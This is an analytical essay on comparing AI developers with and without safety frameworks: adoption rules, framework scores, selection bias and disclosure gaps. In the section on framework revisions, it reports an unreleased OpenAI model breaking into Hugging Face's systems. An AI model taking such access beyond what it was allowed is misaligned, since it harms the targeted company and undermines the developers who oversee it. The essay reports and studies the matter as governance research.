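# Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks as a natural experiment

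## Safety frameworks and the idea of a natural experiment

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon or run cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the earliest frameworks in 2023 and 2024. Some developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, followed later or with less detailed documents, and others have published none.

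It is unclear whether safety frameworks change what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report that drew on more than 100 experts, call the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain because most are recent, companies disclose little, and no standard outside audit exists. One way to find out is to compare developers that have a framework with developers that don't. But a difference between the two groups might not be due to the frameworks, because companies that care about safety are the most likely to write one and would probably have been more cautious than their rivals without it.

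### What a framework contains

*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson) divides a framework into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance, which covers who checks that the company does the first two. The core of most frameworks is what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. The developer promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold.

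Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, sets one such threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In an earlier version, the threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic required a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

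In practice, the sequence starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of published frameworks by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the ones Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They included trials of how much access to the model helps a novice, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory biology questions. Anthropic concluded that this model did not need ASL-3 protections but that a successor might. In May 2025 it launched the successor, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy allowed this as a precaution.

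Anthropic trained classifiers, separate programs that read what users type and what the model writes in real time, to block a narrow class of content that would help someone build a weapon. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways round them. It also listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a cap on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. The weights of a large model are a very big file, so the cap slows a thief down and makes them easier to catch.

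Other frameworks share much of this structure, though not all of it. METR checked twelve of them for nine elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's parameters from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
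| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not understate what a model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the document | 12 |

The elements that every framework includes are the easiest to promise. Commitments to stop building, or to test hard enough to find a model's full abilities, are rarer. Thresholds also mean different things to different developers. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. That measures how often the model refuses, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns how much the model could help someone trying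 to make a weapon. A comparison therefore needs rules for how much a document must contain before its publisher counts as an adopter.

Companies also keep rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic's February 2026 revision separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds remain a commitment whatever competitors do. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI's finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach its highest threshold for cyberattack ability.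 Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra at that threshold, the first of its models to reach it, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards. A company that adopted a framework in 2023 has therefore worked under several different documents since, so "having a framework" is an imprecise description of its situation.

### The order of adoption

Anthropic's first policy dates from 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. At the summit, sixteen developers signed the Seoul commitments, pledging to publish their own frameworks by February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

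Most frameworks date from the year that followed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. In December 2025, METR listed twelve: the three early adopters, then Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twenty signatories had promised a framework, but by METR's count eight had not published one.

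Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. The dates are consistent with that claim, but they are equally consistent with three companies reaching the same idea at slightly different times because they worried about the same risks and employed people from the same small field.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a framework, and Anthropic points to similar moves in New York and the European Union. A framework written to comply with a law is weak evidence of a company's own inclinations, so adoption most clearly reflects choice during the voluntary period, which ran to the end of 2025.

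### The history nobody can observe

Measuring the effect of Anthropic's safety framework would require comparing what the company has done since 2023 with what it would have done over the same years without the framework. That second course of events is the counterfactual, and better disclosure would not reveal it because it never took place.

Anthropic says that its safety policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, such as the classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. The company is well placed to know its own reasons, but it also has an interest in showing that its policy works. It launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before determining that the model had reached the threshold for them. Perhaps the protections were ready because the policy had given engineers a target and committed the company well in advance. Or perhaps Anthropic is simply a cautious company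 that would have built something similar without a policy. The policy's wording at the time does not settle the matter. It called for the higher standard both when a model had reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, so the policy itself was partly responsible for the precaution.

A company's earlier conduct is a poor substitute for the missing history because the models changed so much. In September 2023, by Anthropic's description, they were essentially chat interfaces; by early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and operate a computer. Even a developer with no framework would have had more reason to test for cyberattacks in 2026 than in 2023, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute any resulting increase in testing to the framework.

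Companies that did not adopt frameworks look like a more promising comparison group. They trained models in the same years, with much the same techniques and under the same commercial pressure, so their conduct shows what developers do without a framework. In 2025, according to the November update by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three had frameworks. Suppose that developers without frameworks released models of similar ability and added no such safeguards. The difference could be attributed to the frameworks only if the three companies would have acted like those developers had they not adopted frameworks. There are good reasons to doubt that, which have to do with why companies adopt frameworks.

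### What makes an experiment natural

In a true experiment, a researcher assigns a treatment at random. This makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher determine which units receive the treatment, in a way that is close to random.

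The classic case is John Snow's study of cholera in London. Snow, a physician, suspected that people caught the disease from contaminated water, while most of his colleagues blamed bad air. Two firms, the Lambeth company and the Southwark and Vauxhall company, piped water to south London, and over a large area their pipes ran down the same streets. Both had drawn from the stretch of the Thames that received the city's sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream to cleaner water, while Southwark and Vauxhall kept pumping at Battersea. When cholera struck in 1854, Snow traced the deaths to individual houses and found out which company supplied each one. Over the first seven weeks he counted 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses on Southwark and Vauxhall water, or about 315 per 10,000 houses, and 98 in the 26,107 on Lambeth water, or about 38 per 10,000.

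The way houses had come to have one supplier or the other was close to a lottery. Owners and occupiers had picked a company years before, when the two firms were competing for customers street by street. Nobody could have chosen Lambeth for its clean water, because at the time its water was no cleaner than its rival's. Each firm served rich and poor, large houses and small, and many tenants did not know whose water they drank. Neighbours breathed the same air and differed in little that mattered except their water supply. Snow's totals also included some districts that only one company served, where the two sets of households may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to explain a difference of more than eightfold that way.

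No comparable accident determined which AI developers published safety frameworks. The executives who make that decision also decide how much to spend on testing, whom to hire and when to delay a launch. It is as if households in Snow's London had chosen their water company after the intake moved, and the most health-conscious families had chosen Lambeth. Snow also had about 66,000 houses to study, while the AI industry has at most a few dozen developers worth comparing. The comparison of AI companies therefore resembles a natural experiment in that some units are exposed and others are not, but it lacks the nearly random assignment that made Snow's convincing. Some of the variation may still be closer to chance than the rest. For example, a company that publishes a framework to meet a deadline agreed at an international summit is acting less on its own initiative than one that writes a policy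 unprompted.

### The arithmetic of the raw gap

A little notation makes the problem exact. Suppose some score records how well a developer tests and safeguards its models, from 0 to 100. Call the adopters' average score A₁. Call the average they would have had without frameworks A₀; this is the counterfactual, which nobody observes. Call the non-adopters' average N₀. The raw gap is the plain difference between the two averages that anyone can compute, A₁ − N₀. Subtracting A₀ and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

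A₁ − N₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − N₀)

or, in words:

**raw gap = effect of adoption on the adopters + difference that would have existed anyway**

The second term on the right, A₀ − N₀, is the selection problem. It is the amount by which adopters would have outscored the others even if no company had written a framework, because of the kind of company that tends to write one. The identity holds for any numbers and assumes nothing about how companies behave, so every method for estimating the effect of frameworks has to measure A₀ − N₀, shrink it, or argue that it is small.

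Suppose that adopters average 70 and non-adopters 40. The raw gap is 30, and all of the following are consistent with it.

| Adopters' score without frameworks (A₀) | Effect of adoption (A₁ − A₀) | Selection (A₀ − N₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 75 | −5 | 35 |

In the top row, frameworks account for the whole gap, much as clean water accounted for nearly all of the gap in cholera deaths in the streets Snow studied. In the row where A₀ is 70, frameworks have no effect, and the gap reflects only which companies chose to write them. In the bottom row, frameworks do harm, which could happen if a company that would otherwise have tested widely tested only what its framework lists. Choosing between the rows requires information about A₀, and more precise measurements of the 70 and the 40 would not provide it.

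The identity isolates the effect on the companies that adopted frameworks, which chose them and presumably meant to use them. A company that publishes one because California requires it might respond quite differently. The identity also assumes that the non-adopters' observed scores are what they would have been in a world without frameworks. That is doubtful if companies copy each other, and encouraging others to copy was one of Anthropic's stated aims. If a developer with no framework added classifiers because Anthropic had shown that they worked, its score is higher than it would otherwise have been, and the raw gap understates the effect of frameworks. Selection probably widens the gap while copying narrows it, and the two effects may not cancel.

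Estimating the effect of frameworks takes seven steps. The analyst first classifies the companies, deciding which documents count as frameworks and from what date. The second step is to measure safety practice, which is difficult when companies control most of what outsiders can see, and the third is to compute the raw gap between the groups. The fourth is to examine selection, meaning why some companies adopted frameworks and how they already differed from the others. For comparison, the analyst then chooses non-adopters that resemble the adopters in size, resources and the ability of their models. The sixth step is to check timing, since a framework that affects safety practice should produce a change after its publication, not before. The last step is to test how much the estimate changes when one company switches groups or is dropped, which can be a lot with so few companies.

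## Deciding which developers count as adopters

An analyst can sort companies by what they promised, what they published, or how early and firmly they committed. Of the nine companies compared below, seven count as adopters by the loosest standard and only three by the strictest.

### Three rules for sorting companies

The simplest approach, the signature rule, counts every company that signed the Seoul commitments as an adopter, so it requires no judgement about the quality of a document. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, announced the first signatories on 21 May 2024. By 7 February 2025 it had added Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, signatories pledged to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards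 could not keep its risks below that level. A company that took this pledge seriously might have changed its conduct on signing, before it wrote its own framework.

Signing the Seoul commitments is weak evidence of adoption, since eight signatories had published no framework by December 2025. Counting signatures also ignores promises that companies made elsewhere. Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described commitments by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that resembled those of Western companies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed at Seoul and DeepSeek did not, so counting signatures would put them in different groups even though both have made promises and neither has published a framework.

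Under the publication rule, a company becomes an adopter on the day it publishes its own framework for severe risks. This rule fits the question best because the analyst wants to measure the document's effect, and outsiders can read and date the document. Some documents are hard to classify. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves IBM among the companies without a framework because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices. METR also doesn't count Samsung's published safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a government document and doesn't make Alibaba or DeepSeek an adopter. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it places no mandatory duties on developers based on what a model can do.

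A strict rule would count only companies that published a framework before the Seoul summit and tied duties to capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches "Critical", it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. If frameworks work by obliging staff to act on test results, only those with such duties could be expected to change much. The early cutoff also gives the longest record to study and excludes companies that wrote a framework to honour the summit pledge or comply with a law.

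The drawback of this rule is that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind qualify, and they are the companies whose safety culture is most likely to explain their conduct. The rule also combines two conditions, and a company can meet one without the other. Meta fails only on timing, because it promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. Outsiders also cannot fully check the duties of the companies that qualify. Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) it shared that list only with selected organisations.

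Sorting companies by whether they carry out their frameworks would be better still, but the available evidence is mostly self-reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) classed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' survey answers. It classed OpenAI's as in progress and found the extent of implementation unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta. Sorting on those answers would put xAI level with Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI.

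### Nine companies under each rule

The table covers the nine companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework.

| Company | Seoul pledge | First framework | Signature rule | Publication rule | Strict rule |
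|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | Adopter | Adopter | Adopter |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | 18 December 2023 (trial version) | Adopter | Adopter | Adopter |
| Google DeepMind | 21 May 2024 | May 2024 | Adopter | Adopter | Adopter |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | By March 2025 | Adopter | Adopter | Late adopter |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | 20 August 2025 (draft by March 2025) | Adopter | Adopter | Late and thin adopter |
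| Mistral | 21 May 2024 | None by June 2026 | Adopter | Non-adopter | Non-adopter |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 21 May 2024 | None by June 2026 | Adopter | Non-adopter | Non-adopter |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None by June 2026 | Non-adopter | Non-adopter | Non-adopter |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None by June 2026 | Non-adopter | Non-adopter | Non-adopter |

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic have also published frameworks, and all seven are adopters under both the signature and publication rules.

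Mistral is the least certain entry. European companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Mistral signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, though this is a weak source because it is a copy of a Wikipedia article. If that is right, regulators may hold a Mistral framework that the public cannot read. Mistral has also taken precautions without a public framework. When it previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, it held back the weights until the end of the month so that security firms, vetted partners and state authorities could test the model for weaknesses. "Non-adopter" in the table therefore means only that a company has published no framework, and such a company may still take safety precautions.

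### What xAI's framework contains

xAI is the hardest case among the companies that did publish. Its Risk Management Framework covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The safeguards appear only in outline. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions that the developer gives the model) and filters on what goes in and comes out. METR, checking the version of August 2025, found no conditions for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and no schedule for evaluations.

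Assessments of xAI's framework differ on its thresholds. METR includes xAI among the nine developers that have them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, reports that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version dropped them. Both can be true, because the remaining numbers include pass marks, such as the one for refusing restricted biology and chemistry questions, which METR can count as thresholds although they don't set a level of dangerous ability. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that no procedure at xAI linked a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR had found conditions for halting a release in the 2025 text, but xAI updated the document in between, so the two organisations may have read different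 versions.

According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results, and the model's performance in cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI had only that draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, so an analyst who labels xAI an adopter for all of 2025 would attribute the release to an unfinished framework. It is safer to classify each model by the documents its developer had in force on the release date, and to decide in advance whether drafts count.

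### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt to measure how much frameworks differ in content. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

- Risk identification concerns how a company finds the dangers its models might pose, including ones nobody has listed yet.
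- Risk analysis and evaluation concerns how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model has gone past it.
- Risk treatment concerns the safeguards themselves, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance concerns who decides, who audits and what the company tells outsiders.

Each framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, from no mention to exemplary treatment. Saying that a company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may consider" doing it. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance.

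| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
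| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

SaferAI calculated the last row by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and applying the usual weights. A developer that adopted all of its rivals' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where the combined best practice reaches 75% and the median company 20%. Only Anthropic documented in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

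Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none had a process for finding kinds of danger that were not already on its list. The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which SaferAI describes as aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between the median and 54% could make AI development substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. A comparison of adopters and non-adopters is meant to test that assumption. SaferAI rated documents, and a company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a detailed one. The method also gives credit for promising a process without showing whether the process is any good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework,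 which came third, as the study discloses.

The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions. The most recent comparable ratings are from 2026, when a Future of Life Institute panel of seven experts graded frameworks under the same four headings. The panel gave Anthropic B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D.

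### Adoption as a matter of degree

An analyst could use the scores, rather than a yes-or-no label, to test whether companies with higher-scoring frameworks behave more safely. The label hides large differences, because Anthropic and Cohere both count as adopters under the publication rule even though Anthropic scored more than four times as high. If frameworks change conduct, stronger ones should change it more, so scores would also make a comparison between Anthropic and xAI informative even though both have published frameworks. Counting the elements METR looks for would be a cruder measure, since six frameworks contain all nine elements but have SaferAI scores ranging from 18% to 34%.

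A single overall score, however, treats different kinds of strength as interchangeable. Microsoft and xAI are two points apart overall, but Microsoft scored 28% on risk treatment and xAI 5%. Much of xAI's overall score comes from its description of threat scenarios. If safeguards are what protect the public, the two frameworks are very different. A graded analysis also usually assumes that each extra point has the same effect, so that going from 0 to 16 matters as much as going from 16 to 32, but a framework may have no effect until it obliges somebody to act.

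Reasonable judges also rank the same companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta a point above Google DeepMind, largely because Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. The panel also gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, one step below xAI, although neither has published a framework. The institute says these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the panel's grades partly measure something other than companies' safety frameworks.

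The most serious objection concerns selection. A company that breaks a firm, specific promise risks embarrassment and possibly legal liability, so a company that doubts it will keep a promise has good reason to write "may". The wording of a framework is therefore evidence of intent, perhaps better evidence than the fact that the company published one. High scores could be linked to careful conduct because careful companies write firmer documents, and using the scores in place of the label might make that problem worse.

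For these reasons, the scores are more useful as a check than as the main measure. The publication rule clearly separates adopters from non-adopters and dates each adoption. An analyst can then use the scores to split adopters into those with strong and weak frameworks and see whether the result changes. The analyst can also examine risk treatment separately, because it is the dimension closest to what a company does with a dangerous model.

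### Two classification errors

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when an analyst draws the line between adopters and non-adopters in the wrong place. Suppose every company would score 40 out of 100 for safety practice without a framework, so there is no selection. Suppose also that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each add 20 points, those of Meta and xAI each add 5, and a signature alone adds nothing. The three early adopters then score 60, the two later ones 45, and the remaining four companies 40.

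| How the analyst sorts the nine | Adopters' average | Comparison average | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Publication rule | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Strict rule, Meta and xAI in the comparison group | 60 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| Strict rule, Meta and xAI left out | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Counting signatories as adopters cuts the gap in average scores from 14 to 10, because Mistral and Z.ai join the adopters without having published a framework. The gap shrinks more if those two companies are also the least careful. If they scored 30 each, the gap would be 19 under the publication rule and about 7 under the signature rule, because the switch lowers the adopters' average and removes the weakest members of the comparison group. Counting signatures also dates adoption too early. xAI signed fifteen months before it published its final framework, so its conduct in between would count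 as an adopter's.

Counting weak and strong frameworks equally hides the difference in their effects. The gap of 14 under the publication rule is an accurate average for the five frameworks, but it understates the effect of one like Anthropic's, which is 20 in this example, and overstates the effect of one like xAI's, which is 5. A regulator who relied on the average could conclude that frameworks do little and overlook what the demanding ones achieve. Moving Meta and xAI into the comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because their frameworks have some effect, which raises the average against which the early adopters are measured. Leaving them out gives the right answer here, but it leaves only three companies to compare with four.

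These corrections all widen the gap, which can be misleading. If company culture alone had produced the same nine scores, the gap would still have grown from 10 to 20, because a stricter rule selects companies that are more safety-minded.

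## Measuring safety practice when companies control what is disclosed

It is hard to choose an outcome for comparing developers with and without safety frameworks, because companies decide which of their tests, delays and failures outsiders hear about. A gap between the groups may mean that adopters behave more safely, or only that they disclose more.

### Three requirements for an outcome

The outcome measured must be something a safety framework could change, such as how thoroughly a company tests for biological risks, rather than something like the price of its chatbot.

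The outcome must also be separate from the framework itself. Written capability thresholds and SaferAI scores don't meet this requirement. Adopters do better on both by definition, because a company without a framework has nothing to score. Comparing companies on these measures would show only that adopters have frameworks.

Finally, outsiders must have the same chance of observing the outcome in both groups. Suppose that adopters and non-adopters each test 60% of their models, but adopters report 90% of their tests and non-adopters 10%. Outsiders would see tests for 54% of adopters' models and 6% of non-adopters', a 48-point gap even though both groups test at the same rate. Frameworks might cause some of that gap, because companies often promise in them to publish results, but that would be an effect on disclosure, not on testing.

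The table applies the three requirements to five candidates.

| Candidate outcome | Could a framework change it? | Is it separate from the framework? | Can outsiders observe it equally in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations before release | Yes | Yes | No, they depend on the developer's reports |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer or tester announces it |
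| System card published on time | Yes | Mostly, though some frameworks promise one | Yes |
| Release delayed or restricted | Yes | Yes | Restrictions usually, delays rarely |
| Reported incidents | Yes, upwards or downwards | Yes | No |

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

Safety frameworks most directly govern dangerous-capability evaluations, but the largest count of published safety tests covers companies without frameworks. On 8 October 2026, SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. None was among the twelve developers with frameworks that METR listed in December 2025.

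According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, the researchers listed 741 models built for products and 116 research models. They recorded when each became public, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results specific to that model. A result had to be a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). A general statement that the developer had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count.

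| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result available at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases include the nine. Another 13 releases are not in any of these rows, presumably because their developers said something about safety that was too general to count as a result.

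Start-ups published a result for 20 of their 317 releases (6.3%), and large firms for 11 of 540 (2.0%). These rates depend on how companies package their models, so the threefold gap may not reflect a difference in openness. SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A firm that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a result for only the largest therefore gets 12.5%, while a firm that releases only the largest and publishes the same result gets 100%.

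Differences in how many versions of each model companies release could account for almost the whole gap. If large firms typically released each model in three versions and start-ups in one, the large firms' 540 releases would amount to 180 distinct models, and their 11 results would cover 6.1% of them, close to the start-ups' 6.3%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank companies on safety.

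The period a total covers also matters. One that begins in 2021 includes small early models that nobody would have expected to help with a cyberattack, so it is a poor guide to how developers now treat their most capable models.

### How much testing the silence could hide

SemiAnalysis also cautioned that failing to find a result does not prove that nobody ran a test. The consequences are easy to work out. Let *d* be the share of releases with a published result, and *u* the share of the remaining releases that developers tested privately. Then

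**share tested = d + (1 − d) × u**

The count gives *d* as 3.6% and reveals nothing about *u*.

| Share of undisclosed releases tested privately (u) | Share of all releases tested |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 51.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

If developers may or may not have tested the releases for which they published no results, the share of releases they tested could be anywhere from 3.6% to 100%. The lower bound for testing before release is 1.1%, because only nine of the 31 published results were available by launch. The other 22 appeared later and may come from tests run after release.

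The floor also covers any kind of safety test, including checks for toxic language, and few of the results, if any, concern the severe risks that frameworks address. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

Bounds this wide can leave it unclear which group tests more. Suppose adopters published results for 80% of their releases. Their true testing rate would be between 80% and 100%, and the Chinese developers' between 3.6% and 100%, so adopters could be anywhere from 96.4 points ahead to 20 points behind. Adopters would be ahead as long as the Chinese developers had privately tested fewer than about 79% of the releases without published results. Most people would find that easy to believe, but it is an assumption about private testing, which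 the count of published results doesn't measure.

### What is known about private testing

Chinese regulation makes the bottom of the range implausible for safety tests in general. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, companies that want to register a product with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, need a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 categories of risk, and a model that responds acceptably to sensitive questions. The regulator has received more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. A company with a registered product has therefore done some safety testing, even if it hasn't published any of it.

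However, those tests mostly concern other dangers. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. A developer could pass every check without asking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Registration applies to products and algorithms, so it may not cover every research model a company puts online.

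Outsiders can learn little about the more serious tests at companies such as DeepSeek. The system card for V3.2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek said came close to the best American ones, did not mention safety evaluations before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company appeared to have run none, though it might have kept them private. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does test for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't mention it. The post puts the chance that any such tests match the state of the art at less than one in five. One unnamed source and one writer's estimate are thin evidence, but they suggest that asking only whether a company tests is too crude, because a company that ran a few weak tests would count as having tested.

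A company's silence may itself be evidence about its safety practice. A company with reassuring results has a reason to publish them, since customers and governments would like to see them. If publishing is easy, the companies that stay silent should mostly be those with bad results or none. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure makes the companies that are still silent look worse.

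A Chinese developer's silence is weaker evidence that it did not test its models, because publishing may be politically risky or may not be the company's decision. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a newsletter article by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Z.ai removed its public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Customers who choose a model for its price and open weights may also care little about a biology test. Silence is probably still some evidence, but nobody has measured how much.

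### System cards at the adopters

Public records show whether a company published a system card by launch day, for both adopters and non-adopters. This measures disclosure, so an analyst who uses it should describe the result as an effect on disclosure. Timing still matters in practice, because a card published after launch gives users, journalists and regulators no chance to object beforehand.

Early adopters have missed this standard. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published a model card only some weeks later. xAI also released Grok 4 without a card.

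The explanations from OpenAI and Google show that a company can determine whether a model needs a card by deciding whether it is a frontier model, and can postpone the card by calling the release experimental. Neither omission proves that the developer skipped its tests. But both companies were early adopters with frameworks in force, so having a framework did not guarantee that outsiders would see evidence of testing on the day people began using a model.

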